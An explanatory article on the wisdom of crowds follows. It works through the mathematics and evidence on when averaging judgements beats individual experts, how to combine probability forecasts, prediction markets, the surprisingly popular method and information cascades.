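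The machine alone was more accurate than the tree in every set, so accuracy is not a reason to prefer the tree. Berger and colleagues recommend the tree for decisions in which law, ethics or public trust requires a person's approval, since at least one human endorses every outcome. An organisation can also choose which errors to avoid by adjusting the machine's threshold. If the machine classifies every case as positive, one human's "yes" is enough. If it classifies every case as negative, both humans must say yes. A cancer clinic might prefer a threshold near the first extreme, and an investor one near the second.

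These tests recombined decisions that people had already made on their own. In a working clinic, the second doctor would probably know that a colleague and the machine had disagreed, and might judge the case differently for that reason.

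## When is one good judge better than the crowd?

A crowd loses to one of its members when the others add more error than averaging removes. Take two unbiased judges. The better one has a typical error of σ, the worse one's typical error is r times as large, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The error of their mean is half the sum of their errors, and squaring it gives:

mean's expected squared error = (σ² + r²σ² + 2ρrσ²) / 4

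The better judge's expected squared error is σ². The mean is therefore more accurate only if 1 + r² + 2ρr is less than 4, which is the same as:

r² + 2ρr < 3

When two judges' errors are uncorrelated, the average of their estimates beats the better judge alone as long as the worse judge's typical error is less than √3, or about 1.73, times the better judge's. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 1.30. With a correlation of 1, the average never beats the better judge, and it ties only when the two are equally accurate.

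The parcel guesses illustrate the threshold. Ben's noise is half the size of Cara's and unrelated to it, so r is 2. The mean of their guesses has a squared error of 9, compared with 8 for Ben's guess alone.

In a larger crowd, n − 1 of the n judges might each have typical errors r times as large as the best judge's. If every pair of judges has the same error correlation ρ, then by the same calculation the mean beats the best judge when r²(1 + (n − 2)ρ) + 2ρr < n + 1. The table shows how large r can be before the mean loses to the best judge.

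| Error correlation (ρ) | Two judges | Ten judges | Very large crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 3.32 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 1.46 | 1.71 | 1.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A large enough crowd of independent judges can beat one good judge even with very poor members. When errors are strongly correlated, a judge only 12 per cent better than the rest can do at least as well as a crowd of any size. These results are for the plain average, and if the better judge's estimate were given more weight, that judge would need a larger advantage to match the crowd.

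### The chance of picking the better judge

All this assumes that someone knows who the better judge is. Davis-Stober and colleagues drop that assumption, since they call a crowd wise if it beats a member drawn at random by a rule that may favour the skilled. The truth itself varies from question to question, so for any judgement, whether the crowd's or one member's:

expected squared error = bias² + variance of the judgement + variance of the truth − 2 × covariance of the judgement with the truth

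The variance of the truth is the same for both and drops out of the comparison. The other terms work as follows when the crowd's answer is the plain mean:

- The crowd's bias is the average of the members' biases, so a member who guesses too high offsets one who guesses too low. A member drawn from the crowd brings his or her whole bias.
- The crowd's variance is small if the members' judgements do not rise and fall together. A drawn member has the full variance of a single judge.
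- The covariance measures how well a judgement follows the truth. The crowd's is the average of the members', so a draw that favours the skilled can do better on this term.

A judge picked at random, with equal chances for each member, can't be expected to beat the crowd's average, but a skilled picker can improve on a random choice by favouring judges with little bias, little noise and a good sense of the truth. *When is a crowd wise?* concludes that even if judgements are biased and correlated, one would have to select a highly skilled judge "nearly deterministically" (almost every time) to expect to beat the simple average.

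Suppose two judges have uncorrelated errors and r is 2. If the better judge's squared error is 1, the worse judge's is 4 and the mean's is 1.25. Someone who picks one judge and chooses the worse one a tenth of the time has an expected squared error of 1.3, slightly worse than averaging. The next table shows how often a picker must choose the better judge to match averaging.

| Worse judge's error, relative to the better one's | Chance needed, ρ = 0 | Chance needed, ρ = 0.5 |
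|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Averaging always wins | Averaging always wins |
| 1.5 times | Averaging always wins | 85% |
| 2 times | 92% | 75% |
| 3 times | 81% | 72% |

In the bottom right of the table, where the gap in skill is large and the errors are correlated, a picker who is right three times in four does as well as the mean, so "nearly deterministically" is too strong for those cases. But a picker who only guesses is right half the time and never comes close to matching the mean.

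In the same theory, the crowd has the greatest advantage over its members when their judgements systematically differ as much as possible, as Ann's and Dan's did.

### A crowd that loses its bets

A crowd can judge better than its members and still judge poorly. American football offers a test, because bookmakers handicap the stronger team with a point spread. In an example from the blog Data Colada, a bet on the New England Patriots against the Pittsburgh Steelers paid only if the Patriots won by more than 6.5 points. Las Vegas oddsmakers are good at setting the spread so that each side of the bet has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so bettors seldom do better than chance.

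*Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) reports a season-long experiment in which fans wagered more than $20,000 on professional games. The crowd bet on favourites more often than underdogs although the point spreads were unfavourable to favourites, and bettors did so even when they knew this. The bias grew during the season, which Simmons and colleagues link to fans explaining their wins and losses in ways that encouraged them to trust their intuition. When fans were asked to estimate the difference in points instead of choosing a side, the crowd's predictions were unbiased and more accurate.

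Davis-Stober and colleagues re-analysed these data and found that they fitted the theory. A biased crowd can be wise by their definition, which compares it only with its own members. A hypothetical example shows how much the two standards can differ. Suppose favourites beat the spread in 45 per cent of games and each fan backs the favourite 60 per cent of the time, regardless of the game. Each fan is then right 49 per cent of the time. In a large crowd the majority always backs the favourite, so it is right only 45 per cent of the time, less often than a typical member.

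Now treat the share of fans backing the favourite, 0.6, as the crowd's probability forecast. Its Brier score is 0.27, much better than the 0.51 that a single fan's bet averages when scored as a forecast of 0 or 1. But someone who knew nothing and always said 50 per cent would beat both, with a score of 0.25. The crowd's advantage over its members comes from hedging, and it disappears when the crowd has to place one bet.

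### How much of a record does it take?

To rely on one judge instead of the crowd, someone must identify that judge before the answer is known, usually from past results. Suppose two unbiased judges have independent, normally distributed errors, and we choose the one with the lower average squared error so far. If the worse judge's errors are typically twice as large, we choose the better judge 70 per cent of the time after one question, 92 per cent after five and 98 per cent after ten. Five past questions are enough for this method to match the accuracy of averaging the two judgements. If the worse judge's errors are only 1.2 times as large, we choose the better judge 71 per cent of the time after ten questions and about 90 per cent after 50. In this case, averaging is more accurate than even always choosing the better judge.

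The best judge is harder to identify in a real panel, because among dozens of judges somebody always has a lucky run. In January 2006 the *Wall Street Journal* named the economist Sung Won Sohn the most accurate forecaster on its panel of roughly 50 over the previous six months. Mannes and colleagues report that his forecasts for the next six months ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

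Mannes and colleagues then compared three strategies: relying on the judge with the best record, averaging everyone, and averaging a small crowd of the judges with the best records. They used 40 sets of laboratory estimates from nearly 1,400 people, and about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators made by professional economists between 1969 and 2009. The table gives each strategy's average distance from the truth as a percentage of the typical member's. The figures for small crowds are averages over sizes from two to ten members.

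| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge in the last round | 88 | 85 |
| Best judge over the whole record | 75 | 90 |
| Mean of everyone | 63 | 79 |
| Small crowd, chosen on the last round | 66 | 74 |
| Small crowd, chosen on the whole record | 58 | 76 |

The mean of everyone's judgements beat the judge with the best overall record in 27 of the 40 laboratory datasets and for all six economic indicators. A longer record made the best judge easier to find in the laboratory. It did not help with the economists, where the judge with the best recent result did slightly better than the one with the best long record, though the difference was not statistically significant.

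Choosing a small crowd takes a less informative track record than choosing one judge, since the picker needs to find only some of the better judges. Small crowds usually matched the whole crowd and sometimes beat it by a few points, but the right size varied. In the laboratory, a small crowd chosen by performance in the last round needed five members to match the mean of everyone and never beat it. One chosen by performance over the whole record needed two members to match the mean and seven to beat it. Among the economists, the top three from the last round were enough to beat the whole crowd. The published version of the research, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), uses "select" instead of "small", which describes the method better. Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few judges, so dropping the weakest loses little.

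People tend to follow one or two judges rather than average the whole crowd. Mannes and colleagues asked 80 students to predict an interest rate over 24 rounds by choosing which of 11 economists to follow. The students saw the economists' past forecasts and earned a bonus for accuracy. Those who had to choose between one economist and the average of all 11 chose a single economist 80 per cent of the time. Those who could also pick a subset did so in 59 per cent of rounds, most often choosing two economists. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by averaging all 11 every time. That average missed by 0.48 percentage points, and only three economists did better. Always following the previous round's top two would have missed by 0.51, the top three by 0.47, and the top six by 0.46.

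### Judges without a record

In many jobs nobody keeps a record of who was right. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, show that agreement with colleagues can stand in for one when the question has two possible answers. If one judge is right with probability p and a colleague with probability q, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability:

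pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A judge who is right 80 per cent of the time will agree with a colleague who is right 70 per cent of the time in 62 per cent of cases. A judge who is right 60 per cent of the time will agree with that colleague in 54 per cent. The better judge agrees more often as long as the colleagues are right more than half the time.

Kurvers and colleagues tested whether people who agree more with others are also more accurate, using diagnoses of breast and skin cancer, geopolitical forecasts and questions about which of two cities is larger. The rank correlation between a person's agreement with others and their accuracy was 0.56 for breast cancer and 0.83 or 0.84 for the other three. People chosen for their high agreement over a few dozen cases, without checking any outcomes, were as a group well above average on new cases. Good judges gave more similar answers than poor judges,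 who made many different mistakes.

Choosing judges by how much they agree with others fails on cases where most people are wrong, because it favours those who make the common mistake. It also selects judges whose answers are alike, so averaging them tends to help less. In groups of three deciding by majority, the gain in skill outweighed this loss, and groups whose members agreed more were more accurate.

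### Pooling doctors' diagnoses

Medicine supplies some of the best evidence, because researchers can recombine many doctors' separate diagnoses of the same images. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. On average, a radiologist recalled 76.2 per cent of the women who had cancer and 33.6 per cent of those who did not. Wolf and colleagues drew groups of up to 15 radiologists at random and counted a patient as recalled if enough of the group had recalled her. They tried a majority vote and also quorum rules, which use other thresholds to catch more cancers or cause fewer false alarms.

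With a suitable quorum, groups of five caught 86.1 per cent of cancers with about as many false alarms as a single radiologist. They could instead cut false alarms to 22.6 per cent while catching about as many cancers as one radiologist. The gains levelled off at around nine radiologists. Groups also did better than their own best member under all the rules Wolf and colleagues tried.

A later study led by Ralf Kurvers, one of the same researchers, analysed more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by more than 140 doctors. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* (2016), a group beat its best member only if its doctors were similarly accurate. If they differed too much, combining their decisions gave worse results than following the best doctor. This held across different group sizes and skill levels of the best doctor, and whether the group took a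 majority vote or adopted the most confident doctor's diagnosis. The two findings are compatible because Wolf and colleagues averaged over thousands of random groups, and a typical group can beat its best member even if badly matched groups do not.

A majority vote of three doctors is more accurate than the best doctor alone if the other two correct more of the best doctor's wrong diagnoses than they overturn right ones. If the doctors' errors are independent, this happens when the best doctor's odds of being right are lower than the other two doctors' odds multiplied together. If the others are each right 70 per cent of the time, their odds are 7 to 3 and the product is 49 to 9, so the vote is more accurate only if the best doctor is right less than about 84 per cent of the time. The limit is 69 per cent for colleagues who are right 60 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent for those who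 are right 80 per cent of the time. Weaker colleagues must therefore be closer in skill to the best doctor for the vote to help.

*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same pattern for images of the lower spine. It recommends combining the readings when nothing is known about the individual readers, as is usually the case for a patient, because the group at least beats their average. In Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues' *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (2019), a study of written cases on an online platform, groups of non-specialists beat single specialists on cases from the specialists' own field, so even a doctor's specialism was a poor reason to prefer one opinion. Accuracy rose from 62.5 per cent for one doctor to 75.1 per cent for two and 85.6 per cent for nine,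 according to the Harvard Gazette's *Pooling Doctors' Diagnoses Could Improve Accuracy*.

### The sceptics' case

The strongest challenge to the wisdom of crowds comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which Mannes and colleagues also used. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, treated each forecast of each economic indicator as a separate contest, 8,650 in all. The mean forecast beat every economist in only 1.7 per cent of contests, but beat most of them in 66.8 per cent. In one contest, 85 per cent of the economists beat the mean because four extremely inaccurate forecasts distorted it.

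Reia and Fontanari then replaced the economists with simulated forecasters whose guesses were just as spread out but centred on the truth. The mean guess beat every forecaster in 16.3 per cent of contests and most forecasters in 99.8 per cent. They conclude that crowds owe their reputation mainly to selective attention, because people remember successes such as Galton's ox and forget the failures.

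Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, extended the work to 15,455 contests and also measured the size of the errors. The crowd's forecast was off by about 20 per cent on average, a randomly chosen economist's by 22 per cent and the contest winner's by 15 per cent. ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates from past values, was off by 31 per cent.

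Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. A contest has about 35 economists, so if the crowd were one more entrant with an equal chance of coming closest, it would win about 2.8 per cent of the time. Winning only 1.7 per cent of the time does not show that the crowd is inaccurate, because a forecast in the middle of the range is rarely the closest when the truth lies towards the edge. Nobody knows in advance which economist will win, either. When Mannes and colleagues picked economists on past results from the same survey, the picks did worse than the mean.

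Whether a crowd beats most of its members is also an odd test. Suppose five economists forecast growth of 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.9 per cent, and an unexpected recession brings it down to 1.0. The mean forecast, 3.3, is less accurate than three of the five, yet its error of 2.3 points exactly equals the economists' average error. When everyone errs in the same direction, the mean beats roughly half of the members, and a single high forecast can decide whether it beats more or less than half. The median always does at least as well as half of the economists, as Siqueira Neto and Fontanari point out, but this follows from the definition of a median.

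The average errors are a better test, though a few extreme contests distort them. The crowd was within 5 per cent of the truth in 58 per cent of contests, but in about 3 per cent its error was larger than the true value itself. This easily happens when the true value is close to zero. Mannes and colleagues avoided this distortion by comparing each error with the panel's average error in the same round, and found that the mean reduced error by 21 per cent. Using Siqueira Neto and Fontanari's percentage errors, the reduction is only about 10 per cent.

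The sceptics are right that economists' errors do not scatter evenly around the truth. Reia and Fontanari calculate that in 85 per cent of contests the mean forecast was too far off to have come from unbiased, independent forecasters. Either a lasting bias or a surprise that hit everyone at once, such as a sudden recession, could explain this, and averaging removes neither. But averaging can still be worthwhile when judges are biased. In this survey, an economist would have had to be about a fifth more accurate than a typical colleague to beat the mean, and those who looked best on past results were only 10 to 15 per cent more accurate.

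## Which ways of combining judgements work best?

Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a ceasefire this year at 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The common ways of combining these into a single probability give answers from 0.70 to 0.85.

| Rule | Pooled forecast | Squared error if it happens | Squared error if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.700 | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| Trimmed mean (without the lowest and highest) | 0.733 | 0.071 | 0.538 |
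| Mean | 0.740 | 0.068 | 0.548 |
| Average of the log-odds | 0.757 | 0.059 | 0.573 |
| The same average, extremised by 1.5 | 0.846 | 0.024 | 0.716 |

The best rule depends on why the forecasters disagree. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) divide a forecaster's error into bias, noise and missing information, meaning relevant facts that the forecaster lacks or does not use. They used data from the Good Judgment Project to estimate how much of each component different rules remove. For the project, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania recruited thousands of people to forecast world events in a tournament that IARPA, the research branch of the US intelligence community, began sponsoring in 2011.

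### Mean, median and trimmed mean

Averaging judgements mostly reduces noise. When untrained volunteers made forecasts 30 days before a question was settled, averaging improved their Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by about 0.02 by adding bias and losing information.

Averaging probability forecasts adds a bias because the scale stops at 0 and 1. If the evidence justifies a forecast of 0.9, nobody can be more than 0.1 too high, but someone can be 0.9 too low. Errors therefore tend to pull the mean towards 0.5, and a larger crowd does not fix this.

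The median avoids this pull if errors are equally likely in both directions, and one extreme forecast barely moves it. But it ignores how far the other forecasts lie from the middle, so in a small group it depends heavily on one or two people. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the squared error of a large crowd's median is about 57 per cent higher than that of its mean. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 50 years of research in *Forecast combinations* and found little agreement on which does better in practice.

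A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. In the Good Judgment data, enough trimming removed almost all the bias that averaging had added to the untrained volunteers' forecasts. It made almost no difference for "superforecasters", the top 2 per cent of participants each year. Satopää and colleagues point out that there is no principled way to choose how much to trim before the outcomes are known. Trimming also backfires when the outlier knows something. If the forecaster who said 0.9 had seen a draft of the ceasefire agreement, the trimmed mean would discard the best evidence in the group. (Some arrangements do the opposite and use only the extreme, as when an applicant needs just one of many firms to score them highly.)

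### Averaging the log-odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The five forecasts have odds of 1.5, 2.33, 2.33, 4 and 9, and log-odds of 0.405, 0.847, 0.847, 1.386 and 2.197. The average of the log-odds is 1.137, which corresponds to odds of 3.12 and a probability of 0.757.

Averaging the log-odds corrects the distortion near the ends of the scale, because log-odds have no upper or lower limit. Suppose the evidence justifies odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. One forecaster's odds are four times too high and another's are four times too low, so they say 0.973 and 0.692. The mean of their forecasts is 0.833, while averaging the log-odds gives exactly 0.9. Satopää and colleagues tested a similar method, the probit average, which uses the normal distribution instead of the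 logarithm. It removed nearly all the pull towards 0.5, and they recommend it over the mean, median and trimmed mean for reducing noise.

Averaging log-odds gives near-certain forecasts a lot of influence. If the fifth forecaster had said 0.999 instead of 0.9, the mean would have risen from 0.74 to 0.76, but the log-odds average would have risen from 0.757 to 0.889. A forecast of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so researchers replace such forecasts with figures like 0.01 and 0.99.

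### Extremising

Extremising pushes a pooled probability away from 0.5, towards 0 or 1. The usual formula turns a probability p into:

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This is the same as multiplying the log-odds by a. With a = 1.5, the log-odds of 1.137 become 1.705, and the forecast rises from 0.757 to 0.846. The change improves the expected Brier score only if the real chance of a ceasefire is above about 0.80, halfway between the two forecasts.

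Extremising a pooled probability forecast, which means moving it further from 0.5, can make it more accurate. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two reasons in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Taking the mean pulls the forecast towards 0.5, and forecasters hold back because they know that they lack information. The researchers first thought that extremising only corrected the mean's pull, but they found that it also improved the median, which does not have that problem. Someone who says 0.6 might be much more confident if she knew what the others know, so her caution is reasonable for her own forecast but excessive for the group's.

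Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, use two coins to show that the right pooled forecast depends on what information the forecasters share. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, flips it and gets heads, so the chance that it is the two-headed coin is now 2/3. If two forecasters both saw this flip, they each say 2/3, and the right pooled forecast is also 2/3. If they saw separate flips of the same coin, and both were heads, they still each say 2/3, but the right pooled forecast is 4/5.

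Each head doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed. If two forecasters saw separate flips, the right extremising factor is a = 2, which turns odds of 2 to 1 into 4 to 1. If they saw the same flip, the right factor is a = 1, which means no extremising, because any larger factor would count that flip more than once. If the five ceasefire forecasters had started from even odds and each had independent evidence, the right factor would be 5 and the pooled forecast 0.997. If they had all read the same article, the right factor would be 1. Nobody can tell from the forecasts alone which case applies.

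*The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) describes two earlier sets of experimental data that show this difference. In one, judges probably drew on different knowledge, and averaging more of them, up to 21, made the mean a steadily better guide to whether a statement was true. In the other, judges probably worked from the same information. Averaging as many as 60 of them brought the stated probabilities closer to the actual frequencies, but hardly helped to tell true statements from false ones.

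Baron and colleagues calculated the factor that would have given the best Brier score on 80 two-option questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project. They grouped the forecasters by self-rated expertise on each question.

| Self-rated expertise | Pooled by | Best factor (a) | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Higher | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
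| Lower | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Lower | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Both of Baron and colleagues' explanations fit their results. The median needs less extremising than the mean, and forecasts from people who think they know more, and so hedge less, need less than other people's. But they chose each factor after seeing the outcomes of the same questions, so the improvements are probably larger than anyone could have achieved in advance. In later data they found that the best factor was sometimes below 1, presumably because the forecasters were already too extreme.

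Superforecasters who work in teams need little or no extremising, because they know a lot and share it. The 2022 analysis by Satopää and colleagues tested a more complicated rule that uses the spread of the forecasts to estimate how much of the disagreement is noise and how much is private information. It was the most accurate of the statistical rules that need no past results, and with only five forecasts it matched the best average. But when a crowd consisted almost entirely of teammates, it did worse than the probit average because it counted some of their noise as private information.

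Extremising also assumes that the forecasters started from 50 per cent. Suppose a type of event happens 10 per cent of the time, and two forecasters with separate evidence each raise this to 30 per cent. Together their evidence justifies about 62 per cent. Extremising their forecasts away from 50 per cent by a factor of 2 gives about 16 per cent, which lowers the forecast when it should rise.

### Weights for two judges

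If one judge is more accurate than another, it seems natural to give the better one more weight. In 1969 the economists John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights for two unbiased forecasts. If the judges' typical errors are σ₁ and σ₂ and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the first judge's weight is:

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The second judge gets the remaining weight, 1 − w₁. The formula comes from finding the w₁ that minimizes the expected squared error of the weighted average.

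If two judges have typical errors of 1 and 2, and those errors have a correlation of 0.6, the better judge's weight is 2.8/2.6, or 1.077, and the weaker judge's is −0.077.

| Rule | Weight on better judge | Weight on weaker judge | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights | 1.077 | −0.077 | 0.985 |
| Better judge alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weights that ignore correlation | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.184 |
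| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.85 |

A judge with a negative weight is still useful, because their guess helps show which way the better judge is wrong. With these numbers, when the better judge guesses 1 too high, the weaker one guesses 1.2 too high on average. So if the weaker judge's guess is above the better judge's, the better judge is probably a little too high as well. If the weaker judge guesses 113 and the better judge guesses 100, the best estimate is 99. The weaker judge's weight is negative when the correlation is larger than the better judge's typical error divided by the weaker judge's, which is 0.5 here.

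### Why equal weights often win

Weights that should in theory beat equal weights often do worse on new questions. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. In the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, a plain average of several methods came third on yearly data, according to Wang and colleagues.

The main explanation is that forecasters have to estimate the errors and correlations from past results, and these estimates are noisy. The best weights may also improve on equal weights only slightly, so small mistakes in the estimates can cancel the benefit.

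Suppose two judges' typical errors are 1 and 1.1, and the correlation is again 0.6. The best weights are 0.618 and 0.382, with an expected squared error of 0.870, while equal weights give 0.883. If the errors are normally distributed, weights estimated from 20 past questions give 0.918 on a new question, which is worse than equal weights. Estimated weights do better only with about 72 or more past questions. The problem grows with more judges. For ten equally good judges whose errors are equally correlated, equal weights are the best possible, and weights estimated from 20 questions have an expected squared error 90 per cent higher.

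The puzzle therefore depends on the judges being similar. In the example with errors of 1 and 2, weights estimated from 20 questions have an expected squared error of 1.04, compared with 1.85 for equal weights. But they still do slightly worse than the better judge alone.

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reports that estimated weights are often further from the true best weights than equal weights are. Judges can also change, so weights that suited the past may not suit the future. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), Frazier, Covey and colleagues offer another explanation for the simple average's success. They argue that the usual tests favour it because they often fail to detect real differences in accuracy, and that more efficient ways of estimating the combination can avoid this problem.

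Simpler weights are less affected by estimation error. Bates and Granger also suggested weighting each judge by the inverse of their past squared error and ignoring correlations. Wang and colleagues cite two large comparisons in which this did better than trying to account for correlations. Another option is to forbid negative weights. The same trade-off arises when a program learns weights for several AI models.

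Roger Cooke's method gives experts test questions whose answers the organiser already knows, then weights their other answers by how well they did. Early evaluations looked favourable, but they scored the weights on the same test questions used to set them. Steyvers and Miller, in *Cognition and Collective Intelligence*, report that when Lin and Chen (2009) held some questions back for scoring, the weighted average did about as well as the equally weighted one. Lin and Chen doubted that the test questions were worth the resources they required.

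### How a prediction market aggregates

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks the chance is 70 per cent expects to gain 10 cents by buying at 60 cents. Her purchases push the price up, and people who think it is too high sell. The price at which buying and selling balance serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability.

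If traders all bet to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a standard model of cautious betting, the market price is the mean of their probabilities, weighted by how much money each has. If the five ceasefire forecasters have equal money, the price is 74 cents. If there is a ceasefire, the trader who said 0.9 ends up 22 per cent richer and the one who said 0.6 ends up 19 per cent poorer, so the first has more influence on the next question. People with better records therefore gain influence without anyone calculating weights.

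Real traders also react to news and to the price itself, so a market can bring out information that a single round of averaging would miss. But a rich trader can have more influence than a well-informed one, and a market with few traders may be slow to correct a bad price. Contracts on unlikely events tend to be overpriced.

### Polls against markets in the Good Judgment Project

Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, compared markets with polls in a randomised experiment. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons of the tournament. Some traded in markets. Others stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and saw how they ranked by Brier score.

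In both seasons the market price was more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. But the team polls beat the market when the researchers combined the forecasts with three adjustments:

- They gave recent forecasts more weight than old ones.
- They gave more weight to people with better records.
- They recalibrated the result, which can include extremising it.

The polls had their biggest advantage early in long-running questions. The comparison left out the superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, so it does not show how a market of the best forecasters would have done.

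The performance weights can be quite mild. In the version that Satopää and colleagues later tested, a forecaster's accuracy is 1 minus their average Brier score. Someone who said 0.5 and 0.7 for two events that both happened has an accuracy of 0.83. A newcomer gets 0.75, the accuracy of someone who always says 50 per cent. Even when the weights are applied at full strength, a perfect record earns only a third more weight than no record, though people who update their forecasts more often can also get extra weight. Keeping the weights fairly close to equal limits the damage from a misleading record.

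Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that combining market prices with people's stated probabilities was significantly more accurate than using prices alone, which means the prices did not reflect everything people knew.

### The surprisingly popular answer

A market needs an outcome that settles the bets, and performance weights need past answers. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method that needs neither. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

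Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting votes by confidence does not help, because those who say yes are about as confident as those who say no. But people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who say no expect to be in the minority.

In a hypothetical vote on whether Philadelphia is the capital, 90 per cent of people would vote yes if it were and 60 per cent would if it were not. People know these two figures but not which one applies, so they predict a yes vote between 60 and 90 per cent. Philadelphia is not the capital, so only 60 per cent vote yes, fewer than predicted. "No" is therefore surprisingly popular, and it is correct even though most people voted yes.

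Prelec and colleagues tested this method on 490 yes-or-no judgements about state capitals, general knowledge, whether skin lesions were malignant, and whether artworks were worth more than $30,000. Overall, it made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48 per cent fewer on state capitals but only 14 per cent fewer on general knowledge, where most predictions of the vote were close to 50:50 and rarely changed the result. On the 290 items for which people also gave their confidence, it made 24.2 per cent fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting and 22.2 per cent fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, though the second difference was not statistically significant.

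The art questions show how the surprisingly popular method corrects a shared bias. Most people guess that an unfamiliar artwork is cheap, since most artworks are. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had about a 30 per cent chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority vote of professionals did so only 10 per cent of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to rate a work as high-priced from 50 per cent to about 25 per cent.

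The method cannot supply evidence that nobody has, and it may select the wrong answer if the available evidence is misleading. It can also select a false belief whose holders know it is rare. Suppose 20 per cent of people believe a false rumour and correctly predict that 20 per cent believe it, while the other 80 per cent predict that only 2 per cent do. The average prediction is 5.6 per cent, below the actual 20 per cent, so the rumour is surprisingly popular.

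People could also manipulate the result by predicting too few votes for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with a payment scheme that rewards honest answers. Steyvers and Miller were unsure how well the underlying idea would work for forecasts, because people's guesses about others' forecasts may be biased.

The questions become much harder when people have to rank several options. With five options, the original method would require each person to predict how often others will choose each of the 120 possible rankings. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) proposes asking people to predict only the others' favourite option or a single ranking.

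## Does it help or hurt when people know each other's answers?

When judges hear each other's answers, they share information, which makes them more accurate on average. It also makes their errors more alike, so averaging cancels less of the error. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara, who guessed 86, 84 and 78 lb for the 80 lb parcel, hear one another's guesses and all switch to the mean, 82.7 lb. Their average squared error falls from 18.67 to 7.11, because Ann and Ben improve by more than Cara gets worse. But the squared error of their mean was already 7.11, so the crowd's estimate is no better.

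Communication improves the crowd's answer only if it moves the mean towards the truth. This could happen if Cara had seen a label on the parcel and told the others, or if the people who were furthest off changed their guesses most. A persuasive person who is wrong can move the mean away from the truth.

### How sensible people can copy a wrong answer

In an information cascade, people who choose one after another ignore their own evidence and copy those who went before. Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this in 1992, and so did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. Suppose people choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B, and B is better. Each person has a private tip that is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others' tips. Everyone can see what earlier people chose, but not their tips.

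1. The first person has only her own tip. It wrongly favours A, so she chooses A.
2. The second person can infer her tip from her choice. His own tip also favours A, so he chooses A too. (If it had favoured B, the evidence would have been balanced, and we assume he would have followed his own tip.)
3. The third person sees two choices of A. Each tip counts 7 to 3 in favour of the restaurant it names, so the odds on A are 49 to 9. Her own tip favours B, which lowers the odds to 7 to 3, but A is still the better bet and she chooses it.
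4. The fourth person knows that the third would have chosen A whatever her tip, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was and also chooses A, as does everyone after him.

A thousand people can end up in the worse restaurant because of two bad tips, even though nobody has reasoned badly. If the first two people disagree, their tips cancel out and the third person chooses as if they were first. When each tip has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the first two are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09, so a long queue settles on the right restaurant 49 times in 58, or 84.5 per cent of the time. A majority of five people who choose separately is right almost as often (83.7 per cent), and a majority of 101 is almost always right.

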